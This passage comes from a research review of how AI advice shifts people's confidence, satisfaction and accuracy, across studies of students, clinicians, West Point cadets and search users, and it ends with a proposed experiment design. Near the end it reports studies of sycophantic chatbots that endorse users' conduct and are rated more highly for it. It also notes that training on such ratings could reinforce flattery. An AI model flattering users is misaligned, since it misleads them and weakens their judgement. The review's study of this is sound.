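| With AI, feedback and fewer points for more help | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.72 |

People who had practised with the AI alone scored slightly lower than people who had practised without it, but the difference was not significant. They predicted slightly higher scores for themselves. If losing access to the AI had made them doubt themselves, they should have predicted lower ones.

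On average, every group underestimated its score by between half a question and one question. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they underestimated, or in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tested whether the gap between predicted and actual scores differed between groups, but not whether the predictions themselves did, so the small difference in predictions may be due to chance.

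The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask the assistant for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 51%, but the evidence for this is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in the odds to a 133% increase. People who received feedback did about as well as people who had never used AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss without producing a gain. It did not clearly make them better judges of their own ability.

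People who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test. Their odds of getting a test question right were 32% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of problems on which they asked for a complete answer. The researchers adjusted for people's initial confidence, but weaker students may still have asked for more answers because they needed them.

This assistant was unusually cautious, which may explain why access to it did so little harm. Only 39% of the people who practised with the AI alone asked for a complete answer. Participants also knew they would have to take the test without help. An assistant that immediately solved every problem might have had a larger effect on both skill and confidence.

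Confidence can stay higher even after people stop using the AI. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, most participants were initially less confident than the AI, and after the AI was removed, people's confidence remained closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

### Why confidence might fall

When people do lose confidence, several explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

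People may lose confidence because the work no longer feels like theirs. In the Penn State experiment, people who copied the AI's text felt nearly 20% less ownership of it than people who wrote without AI, and they also had less self-confidence. People who collaborated with the AI showed neither drop. But the researchers measured both feelings after the same task, so one need not have caused the other. Penn State also reports that self-confidence and a sense of meaning stayed lower after people went back to writing for themselves, but it doesn't list ownership among these lasting effects. If low ownership alone had kept self-confidence down, self-confidence should have recovered once people had written their own text.

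People may also lose self-confidence because they compare themselves with a better performer. Yidan Yin, a researcher on the Penn State experiment, suggests that people who copy an AI's work see that it does the job well and could replace them. But people who collaborated with the AI also saw what it could do, and they didn't lose self-confidence. People in the event-planning experiment didn't either, relative to those without advice, although the advice contained more steps than most people thought of alone. Seeing an AI do good work therefore doesn't seem to be enough to lower self-confidence, but it may be more discouraging when people have no work of their own to compare with it.

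Researchers could test these two explanations separately. Some people could write a text and then see a better one by an AI, so they could compare the two without losing ownership of their own. Others could copy a mediocre text, which would remove ownership without giving them a reason to feel outperformed.

Passive users also miss the chance to succeed. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, which concerns employees' dependence on AI, argues that people come to believe in their ability by doing difficult things successfully, so an AI that takes over the important tasks removes the experiences that build confidence. This would explain why copying lowered self-confidence and collaborating didn't. It would also make AI only one of many possible causes, since a helpful colleague could take away the same opportunities.

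None of these explanations accounts for the fall in the event-planning experiment, where people without advice lost just as much self-confidence. They may have learned that planning an event is harder than they expected. If so, we would expect their self-ratings to fall right after they finished a plan, but the ratings tended to rise then.

Tiredness fits the timing better. Someone can be pleased with a finished plan and still feel less able to write another. Tiredness would also explain why participants in the news study did worse at the end of a session but recovered before the next one. Neither study measured tiredness, but researchers could test for it by giving some people a break before the last task. The break should restore some confidence if people are tired, but not if they have learned that the task is hard.

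## Confidence among clinicians and military trainees using AI

Even among clinicians, AI help raised average confidence in most studies, sometimes without improving their accuracy. Their confidence fell mainly when the AI disagreed with them. Trained people might be harder to mislead or reassure than the participants in the experiments described so far, because they have more knowledge to weigh against an AI's advice. Most of those participants were volunteers who knew little about the subject and lost at most a few cents by being wrong.

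### Referring children for autism assessment

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and medical trainees to read the records of four children each and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, participants had a tool that underlined sentences matching the official diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis.

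Participants were right 62.5% of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time (four of ten decisions) when it was wrong. The gap may reflect automation bias, but ten decisions is a small sample, and all ten concerned the same two children, whose records may have been harder to judge. Overall accuracy was no better with the tool (57.1%) than without it (66.7%), and the difference could be due to chance.

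Leroy and colleagues scored confidence as 0 for "not confident", 1 for "confident" and 2 for "very confident". Confidence averaged 1.33 with the tool and 1.09 without it. The p-value was .058, just above the usual threshold of .05, yet they write in their discussion that participants were "significantly more confident" with the tool. Their test treated the 84 decisions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the evidence could be stronger or weaker than the p-value suggests.

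Most of the increase came from people still in training. Their average confidence was higher with the tool than without it (1.15 vs. 0.70), but their accuracy was lower (55% vs. 65%). People who had completed their training were about equally confident with the tool (1.50) and without it (1.45). The study was too small to establish that the two groups responded differently. Confidence was no lower when the tool's suggestion was wrong (1.40) than when it was correct (1.31), so it didn't help identify the tool's mistakes.

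### Surer of the same diagnosis

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of readings. Ten radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) read 112 mammography examinations, assigning a BI-RADS category to each breast and rating their confidence from one to five. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's output and their own earlier answers, and could change the category or the confidence rating. This produced 2,230 pairs of readings.

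| What changed at the second reading | Readings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 325 | 14.6% |
| Category only | 112 | 5.0% |
| Both | 104 | 4.7% |
| Neither | 1,689 | 75.7% |

After seeing the AI's output, the residents were more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. The share of readings that exactly matched the category chosen by two experts hardly changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did improve on the most important cases, the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to suggest a biopsy. They rated 72.0% of these as that suspicious before seeing the AI's output and 82.3% afterwards.

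Whenever residents changed a rating, they had to choose a reason. They said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked in 36.6% of category changes, and that they trusted the AI over their first judgement in 32.4%. When they changed only their confidence, those figures were 5.5% and 83.4%. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that many of these changes may be "passive reassurance", in which a resident feels surer because of the AI's output without having seen anything new in the image.

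The list of reasons may have exaggerated this. The only other choice was "other or unclear", so a resident whose reading the AI had confirmed had no way to report that. Reassurance can also be reasonable, because agreement from a fairly accurate tool is evidence that a reading is right. To find out whether it was justified, the researchers would need to compare how confidence changed on readings that matched the experts with how it changed on readings that didn't. They would also need a group that read the images twice without AI, since a second look alone may make people more confident.

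Explanations can raise clinicians' confidence too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians were 12.25% more confident in their diagnoses when the AI explained its output. Their confidence was almost as high for uncertain AI predictions (7.69) as for confident ones (7.82). Written explanations also slightly raised physicians' confidence in the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues.

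### When the AI agrees and when it disagrees

An average can hide a fall in confidence if the AI agrees with people more often than it contradicts them. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, reported results separately for agreement and disagreement. Twelve dermatologists each judged 100 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone and later while seeing an AI's diagnosis, its displayed confidence and their own earlier answers. They rated their confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to percentages.

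Average confidence barely changed, from 65.0% alone to 66.8% with the AI. But it rose from 67.0% to 79.1% when the AI agreed with a dermatologist's first answer, and fell from 61.7% to 44.3% when the AI disagreed. The table further divides the images by who was right at first.

| First answers | Share of images | Confidence alone | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 67.9% | 80.3% |
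| Both wrong | 8% | 62.3% | 69.8% |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 60.8% | 46.0% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 10% | 63.2% | 47.9% |

Dermatologists' confidence fell by about 15 points when the AI disagreed with them, whether they had been right or wrong. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed, even if both were wrong.

The fall in confidence was mostly appropriate, because the dermatologists were less accurate on images where they had initially disagreed with the AI. After seeing its diagnosis, they gave the right final answer on only about half of those images, compared with 88% of the images where they had agreed. Their confidence also became a better guide to their accuracy. They were 6.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones without the AI, and 19.5 points more confident with it. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6% with the AI.

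These results also show why studies of the same tool could reach opposite conclusions about average confidence. The dermatologists disagreed with the AI on 37% of the images. If they had disagreed on more than about 41%, and had still reacted to each agreement and disagreement as they did, their average confidence would have fallen. Researchers who choose harder images could therefore get more disagreement and find that the tool lowers average confidence.

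The dermatologists changed their diagnosis in 43% of disagreements, so their second confidence rating then referred to a different answer, which complicates comparison with the first. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI, addressed this problem with an additional analysis of only the trials in which people kept their first answer. In those trials, the change in confidence was still 1.08 points lower on a seven-point scale when the AI contradicted their answer than when it confirmed it.

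Participants in that experiment had no professional training, but they changed their answers about as often as the dermatologists did. They switched in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction (6.0 seconds on average, compared with 2.7), so disagreement seems to have made them stop and think.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that eye specialists and trainees reading retinal images became more confident when an AI matched their assessment and less confident when it didn't. A study of dermatologists found the same pattern, but only 12 took part, and all were co-authors of that paper.

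Clinicians may underestimate how much an AI's disagreement affects them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two said they did when it conflicted with their first impression. Most of the radiologists thought the tool gave too many false alarms, so their distrust may have been deserved. Still, the dermatologists' behaviour suggests an AI that disagrees with professionals can change many of their decisions.

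#### A reminder at the moment of disagreement

The moment when a person disagrees with an AI may be a good time to intervene, if disagreement prompts people to think again. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 physicians ten written cases and advice from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. They randomly assigned the physicians to different statements about who was responsible for the diagnosis. One group received reminders of responsibility specifically when they disagreed with the AI.

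That group got 71.7% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% for a control group. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 points in the group with reminders, 15 in the control group, and 38 among physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

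The researchers converted ratings on a one-to-seven scale into percentages, so the gaps are less precise than they look. When the AI agreed with them, physicians moved to the next case without rating their confidence again, so the experiment can't show whether the reminders reduced false reassurance.

### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best comparison between military trainees and the public. The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which could be wrong, and the cadet could revise the identification.

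The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

Cadets were about half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer recommended by the AI. They did so in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the AI's advice was wrong and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

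It is less clear that military training was the reason. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A score from five practice rounds is too rough to adjust fully for this difference in skill. The cadets also took part three years after the public and knew more about AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. But these figures may count people who were right from the start and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice. The researchers say they kept only easy trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. There were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so cadets would have had about 524 easy trials with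 AI advice in total. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

#### What "confidence" meant

In both experiments, "high confidence" and "low confidence" describe the adviser, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets seem to have paid more attention than the public did to evidence about reliability, which would affect their confidence in the adviser. We don't know how the advice affected their confidence in their own decisions, because neither experiment asked people how sure they were of an identification.

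Horowitz and Kahn also inferred people's self-confidence from the number of practice rounds they got right. People who got none right changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. This fits the idea that self-confident people are less easily influenced. However, the practice score measures skill, and skilled people would have less need to change their answers however confident they felt.

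Some knowledge of AI may make people more willing to follow its advice. In the nine-country survey, the estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but they counted switches to both right and wrong answers.

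### Where expertise helps

Expertise protected accuracy most clearly in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 20 radiology residents. The residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sensible or deliberately misleading.

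| | Right decision about care, sensible estimate | Right decision about care, misleading estimate | Median confidence in the AI's estimate, sensible → misleading (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 → 3 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 → 1 |

The advanced residents recognised the misleading estimates and ignored them. The early-stage residents had some doubts but often followed them anyway. The misleading estimates differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, so the advanced residents might have missed smaller errors. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Atman and colleagues asked only about confidence in the AI, so their results don't show whether the residents' confidence in their own decisions matched their accuracy.

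*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) offers better evidence on that question. In the study, 21 endoscopists, ten of them experts, diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, then diagnosed each growth again at least two weeks later with an AI's help. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses at each level of confidence.

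| Endoscopist's confidence | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| Low | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| High | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| Very high | 85.3% | 88.2% |

The endoscopists rated their confidence "very high" for 29% of diagnoses with the AI and 21% without it, and these very-high-confidence diagnoses were more often right with the AI. Their confidence therefore rose and became a better guide to their accuracy, whereas in the film-trivia experiments people's confidence rose sharply as their accuracy fell. The AI's accuracy probably explains much of this difference, since it was right about 85% of the time when it gave a clear answer.

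Expertise doesn't seem to explain it, because confidence predicted accuracy among both experts and non-experts. Wrong advice even reduced experts' accuracy slightly more: when the AI misdiagnosed a growth, its help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 0.45 for experts and 0.63 for non-experts. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious, since they were more willing to accept a mistaken warning that a growth might become cancerous.

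The experts were also less confident than the non-experts, both with and without the AI. By contrast, in a study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians with at least 11 years of experience were the most confident. AI support raised average confidence across all groups from 3.9 to 4.2 out of six. Experience therefore has no consistent link with clinicians' confidence.

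Labelling advice as coming from an AI can also raise experts' confidence more than other doctors'. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when a label attributed the advice to an AI instead of a human. For physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays, the difference was 0.06 points and could be due to chance.

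Experts tend to change their minds less often. In the study of retinal images, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions when the AI's first choice differed from theirs, while experts changed 42.6%. Trainees probably had more mistakes to correct, so this difference doesn't prove that they relied on the AI too much.

Many comparisons between junior and senior clinicians include too few people to be conclusive. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, whose confidence rose with an AI's help while their accuracy did not significantly improve. Average confidence rose from 3.51 to 3.73 out of five among the nine senior clinicians (p = .035) and from 3.00 to 3.69 among the seven juniors (p = .073). The juniors' increase was three times as large but, unlike the seniors', was not statistically significant.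 *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that AI made no significant difference to confidence at either level of experience, but it had only one junior and one senior reader.

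## Satisfaction with the tool and with the decision

People can be very satisfied with an AI tool that misleads them, and they sometimes prefer a version that makes its mistakes harder to notice. Satisfaction scores are also ambiguous because people may be judging the tool, how they reached the decision, or how the decision turned out.

Surveys need separate questions about satisfaction with the tool, with how the decision was made, and with the outcome. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot whether to have surgery or physiotherapy for a damaged knee may like its quick answers, feel rushed into choosing surgery, and be delighted a year later when the knee has healed.

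| Target | Typical item | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | "How would you rate your experience with the chatbot, from 1 to 5?" | Right after using it |
| The process of deciding | "I feel I have made an informed choice." (agree or disagree) | After the choice, before the result |
| The outcome | "How satisfied are you with the result, from 0 to 100?" | Once the result is known |

The question "Are you satisfied with your decision?" could measure satisfaction with either the process or the outcome. A patient asked before knee surgery can judge only how they decided and what they expect. If asked a year later, the same patient may rate a careless decision highly because the knee healed well.

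### The decisional conflict scale

Medical researchers often measure the decision process with the decisional conflict scale. O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, defines decisional conflict as a state of uncertainty about a course of action. Researchers needed the scale to evaluate decision aids for patients. *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995) reports a test of it with 909 people who were deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening.

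The full version has 16 statements. They cover how informed, supported and certain people feel, how clear they are about what matters to them, and whether they think they have decided well. People answer each one from 0 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"), and the total score is:

score = 25 × (sum of the 16 answers) / 16

Scores range from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). According to the manual, people who score below 25 tend to act on their decision, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay it or feel unsure about carrying it out. Someone who chooses "agree" for every statement scores 25, and someone who agrees with half and is neutral about the rest scores 37.5.

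Only three of the 16 statements measure felt uncertainty directly: "I am clear about the best choice for me", "I feel sure about what to choose" and "This decision is easy for me to make". A patient who strongly disagreed with these three and strongly agreed with the other 13 would have the highest possible uncertainty sub-score, 100, but a total of only about 19. Researchers should therefore report the sub-score separately when they study whether information from an AI makes people less certain.

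A low score doesn't show that someone has chosen well. A patient could strongly agree with "I know the benefits of each option" after reading a chatbot's convincing but wrong summary. The manual cites a study in which people with more decisional conflict were more likely to fail a knowledge test, so how informed people feel is related to how much they know. But that relationship could weaken or reverse when the information is wrong. Researchers can check for this by testing what patients know, even if the best choice depends on each patient's values.

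### Searching with a language model

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared users' satisfaction to their accuracy. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every question had a right answer. Some participants used a traditional search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. For the fifth and last question, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model usually got wrong.

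| | Traditional search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right answers, first four questions | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right answers, last question | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Participants gave these ratings after the last question, which means that many of them praised the tool just after it had misled them. They also rated its results as no less reliable than the traditional search engine's.

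Of the 51 people using the language model, 27 got wrong figures on the last question. None of them noticed, and all chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate figures, often because they had reworded the question or searched several times, and all chose the right car.

The participants had some reason to be satisfied with the tool, since it had halved the time they needed on the first four questions without making them less accurate. But when people rate a tool, they can't take into account mistakes they don't know about.

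In a second experiment, 120 people used a language model. One group saw no highlighting, a second saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining figures in green. On a question where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to search again.

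This was close to a best case for highlighting. The researchers had given the model the correct figures for every search after the first one on that question, so checking usually helped, whereas an ordinary tool might repeat its mistake.

Participants rated the search experience 4.2 on average without highlighting, 3.9 with red only and 3.7 with both colours. The version with the highest accuracy had the lowest rating. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of satisfaction.

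### Personal advice and well-being

Researchers often can't mark an answer to a personal problem as right, but they can check whether people are better off later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 British adults. Each person talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies and interests.

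Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers also combined questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of life into one measure of well-being. Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the problem group than in the hobbies group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level.

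The two groups also gave similar answers to the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the gap was the same for advice about hobbies. A developer who surveyed only people who followed the advice would have found them relatively pleased with it, and might have wrongly concluded that the chatbot's help with personal problems was the reason. The question is also confusing for people who followed no advice, because it asks about "the advice you followed."

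Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It also doesn't show that the advice was bad, because someone might make a better career choice without feeling any different three weeks later.

### What agreement and outcome contribute

People's satisfaction with an outcome depends partly on whether the tool agreed with them. Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations*, using 101 people and four simulated decision-support systems (DSSs). Participants made 40 everyday choices, such as which shoes to wear for a day in Rome when a storm was possible. After each choice, they saw the system's choice, then learned which of the two the system had carried out and what happened. They rated their satisfaction with each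 outcome from 0 to 100.

Average satisfaction was 79.6 after good outcomes and 37.1 after bad ones, a difference of 42.5 points. It was 68.6 when the system had agreed with the participant and 48.1 when it had disagreed, a difference of 20.5 points. Agreement therefore raised satisfaction about half as much as a good outcome did, and by about the same amount whether the outcome was good or bad. Participants whose feet got wet were less dissatisfied if the system had agreed with their choice of shoes.

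The system's general record mattered much less. Satisfaction was only 1.9 points higher with systems that produced good outcomes in six out of ten choices than with those that did so in four. Two more good outcomes in ten choices is a small difference for participants to notice. When the system disagreed and the outcome was good, though, people were about eight points more satisfied if the system had the better record, perhaps because they took the disagreement as a sign of expertise.

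The effect of agreement may be partly due to participants' control over the outcome. The researchers analysed only the disagreements in which the system carried out its own choice, and left out those in which it carried out the participant's, so the 20.5 points may include people's annoyance at being overruled. The researchers also decided in advance which outcomes would be good, so participants could be satisfied or dissatisfied regardless of how well they decided.

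People's ratings of an AI's performance also depend strongly on whether they agree with its decision, according to *When more precision is worse* (2026). A tool may therefore get lower ratings when it corrects its users, even though that is part of its job.

### Preference and performance

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) that researchers were judging AI explanations by how much people liked and trusted them. They drew on earlier evidence that preference does not predict performance on mental tasks, and tested this with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

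Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The 65 people who received explanations saw two kinds: a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and photographs of meals that it classed as similar.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI overall | 63% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
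| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer mistakes with them than with the photographs. The photographs could make an error obvious, for example when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In a separate study, one participant said that if the AI recognised a steak, it probably knew more than they did about the fat in it. An ingredient list may have made the AI seem knowledgeable.

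Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so the preferred one was worse only at helping people reject wrong advice. Preferences also changed with the task. When other participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. People may therefore prefer one explanation in a demonstration and another in real use.

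Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

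Nobody could check who had been right in those conflicts. The other two experiments used invented situations based on online posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the results were similar. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have arisen because disapproval made people less sure of themselves and less happy with the chatbot.

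Ratings from ordinary use fit this pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could lead them to false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. This held across topics. However, the data cover only people who chose to leave feedback, and people who have such conversations may be more generous with their ratings.

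Users' preferences still matter, because people won't keep using a tool they dislike. But developers also use these preferences to train models. If users give high ratings to flattery or to answers with errors they can't see, training on those ratings could produce more of both.

### Does satisfaction track confidence?

Satisfaction and confidence rise together when they have the same cause, such as agreement between the user and the AI. Agreement made people more satisfied in the experiment by Musicò and colleagues, and it made dermatologists more confident in the study by Maron and colleagues. Flattery from a chatbot raised both people's ratings of it and their belief that they were right.

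Other causes affect only satisfaction. Using a language model raised ratings of the search experience by 1.3 points but did not change ratings of the results' reliability. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the same advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. The label did not significantly change how strongly they felt they were in the right.

The decisional conflict scale includes both "I feel sure about what to choose" and "I am satisfied with my decision", so any relationship between its total score and either feeling is partly built in. The total score therefore can't settle the question. Researchers would need to ask users for the probability that the answer is right and for a separate satisfaction rating, while varying the tool's speed, agreement and accuracy independently.

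If satisfaction can be high while decision confidence is low, or the reverse, a developer could see any of four combinations. Each could lead the developer to a wrong conclusion if nobody has measured accuracy.

| Satisfaction | Decision confidence | Tempting conclusion | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The tool works well and is ready for release | Users may be accepting mistakes they can't see |
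| High | Low | Users like the tool but need reassurance | Their doubts may be justified, and reassurance would stop them checking |
| Low | High | Users decide well, so only the interface needs fixing | They may be confidently wrong and annoyed by useful corrections |
| Low | Low | The tool has failed | Its warnings may have made users more accurate, at the cost of time and comfort |

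## Designing a study of confidence, satisfaction and accuracy

A research team testing whether more information from an AI, or longer engagement with it, makes people less confident can borrow its task from Spillner and colleagues. Their participants read a university student's record and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. People in their pilot study got about 70% right without help, so the task was hard enough for advice to be useful, but not so hard that people should always copy the AI.

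For each student, participants give an answer and the probability that it is right. For some students, they also estimate how many of the next year's 12 courses the student passed, and give a range they are 90% sure contains the true number. The team needs both measures because extra information can make people more confident in an answer but also lead them to give wider ranges.

Each participant judges 40 students, without AI for the first ten and the last ten. What participants see for the middle 20 depends on their group.

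| Group | What the AI provides for students 11–30 |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| 4 facts, one message | An answer and comments on four facts in the record |
| 4 facts, five messages | An answer, then one fact in each of four further messages |
| 12 facts, one message | An answer and comments on 12 facts |
| 12 facts, five messages | An answer, then three facts in each of four further messages |
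| Late start | The same as "4 facts, one message", but only from student 21 |

### Random assignment

After the first ten students, a computer assigns people to groups at random. If people could choose their group, those who wanted advice might be less confident to begin with, as they were in the first event-planning experiment, and this would distort the comparison.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much comparing people by how they chose to use AI can distort estimates of its effect. In the second experiment, 308 people practised fractions with an AI assistant and 277 practised without one, and then everyone took a short test without AI. The group with access averaged 71% and the group without it 77%, so access lowered scores by only about six points. Within the group with access, the gap was 24 points: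 people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers averaged 65%, and those who said they hadn't used it averaged 89%. The people who didn't use it were probably better at fractions or more motivated, although an easy three-question pretest had shown no significant difference.

For this reason, the team compares everyone assigned to each group, including people who barely read the AI's messages.

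Dropping participants can also undo random assignment. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 3% of the group with AI and 26% of the group without it, leaving fewer weak performers in the group without AI. The gap between the groups on the final test was 17 points in this experiment and six in the second, which used the pretest to decide whom to exclude. Other changes may explain part of the difference. The team should therefore exclude people only for what they did before assignment.

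### How often the AI is wrong

The team writes the AI's messages in advance and makes its answer right for 15 of the 20 students, because a real model would make too few mistakes to study. Spillner and colleagues found that even simple models could predict the students' results with over 95% accuracy, which would mean about one mistake in 20. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) kept their model's true accuracy of 92.5%, so it made only three mistakes in each block of 40 face pairs. They acknowledge that this may have been too few to detect effects of wrong advice.

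The team prepares both right and wrong advice for each student. For each participant, the computer randomly picks the five students shown with wrong advice. Otherwise the wrong advice might fall on unusually hard cases, and the team couldn't separate its effect from that of the cases' difficulty. The computer also picks five students at random for each participant in the group without AI but shows no advice, so the team can split that group's results in the same way.

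The AI's accuracy can affect the results even when the team sets it in advance. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people who see a tool make more mistakes may become less willing to follow it. The results would so apply to an AI that is right three times out of four, and the team would need further groups to learn about a more accurate one.

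The share of cases that come with advice can also affect whether people use it. Raji and Liu discuss a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing for half of them, but use it if it were always available.

A long trial that switches the AI on and off at random from case to case can underestimate the AI's effect on accuracy, as an example based on *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows. Suppose constant exposure to an AI eventually makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and exposure on half the cases makes them only 10 points more likely. If the AI is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, following it instead of giving the opposite answer raises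 a person's chance of being right from 25% to 75%, a gain of 50 points. The trial would miss half of the 10-point difference in how often people follow the AI, and so underestimate its effect on accuracy by five points. The team avoids this error by giving the four main AI groups advice on all 20 students.

### What participants know and what they earn

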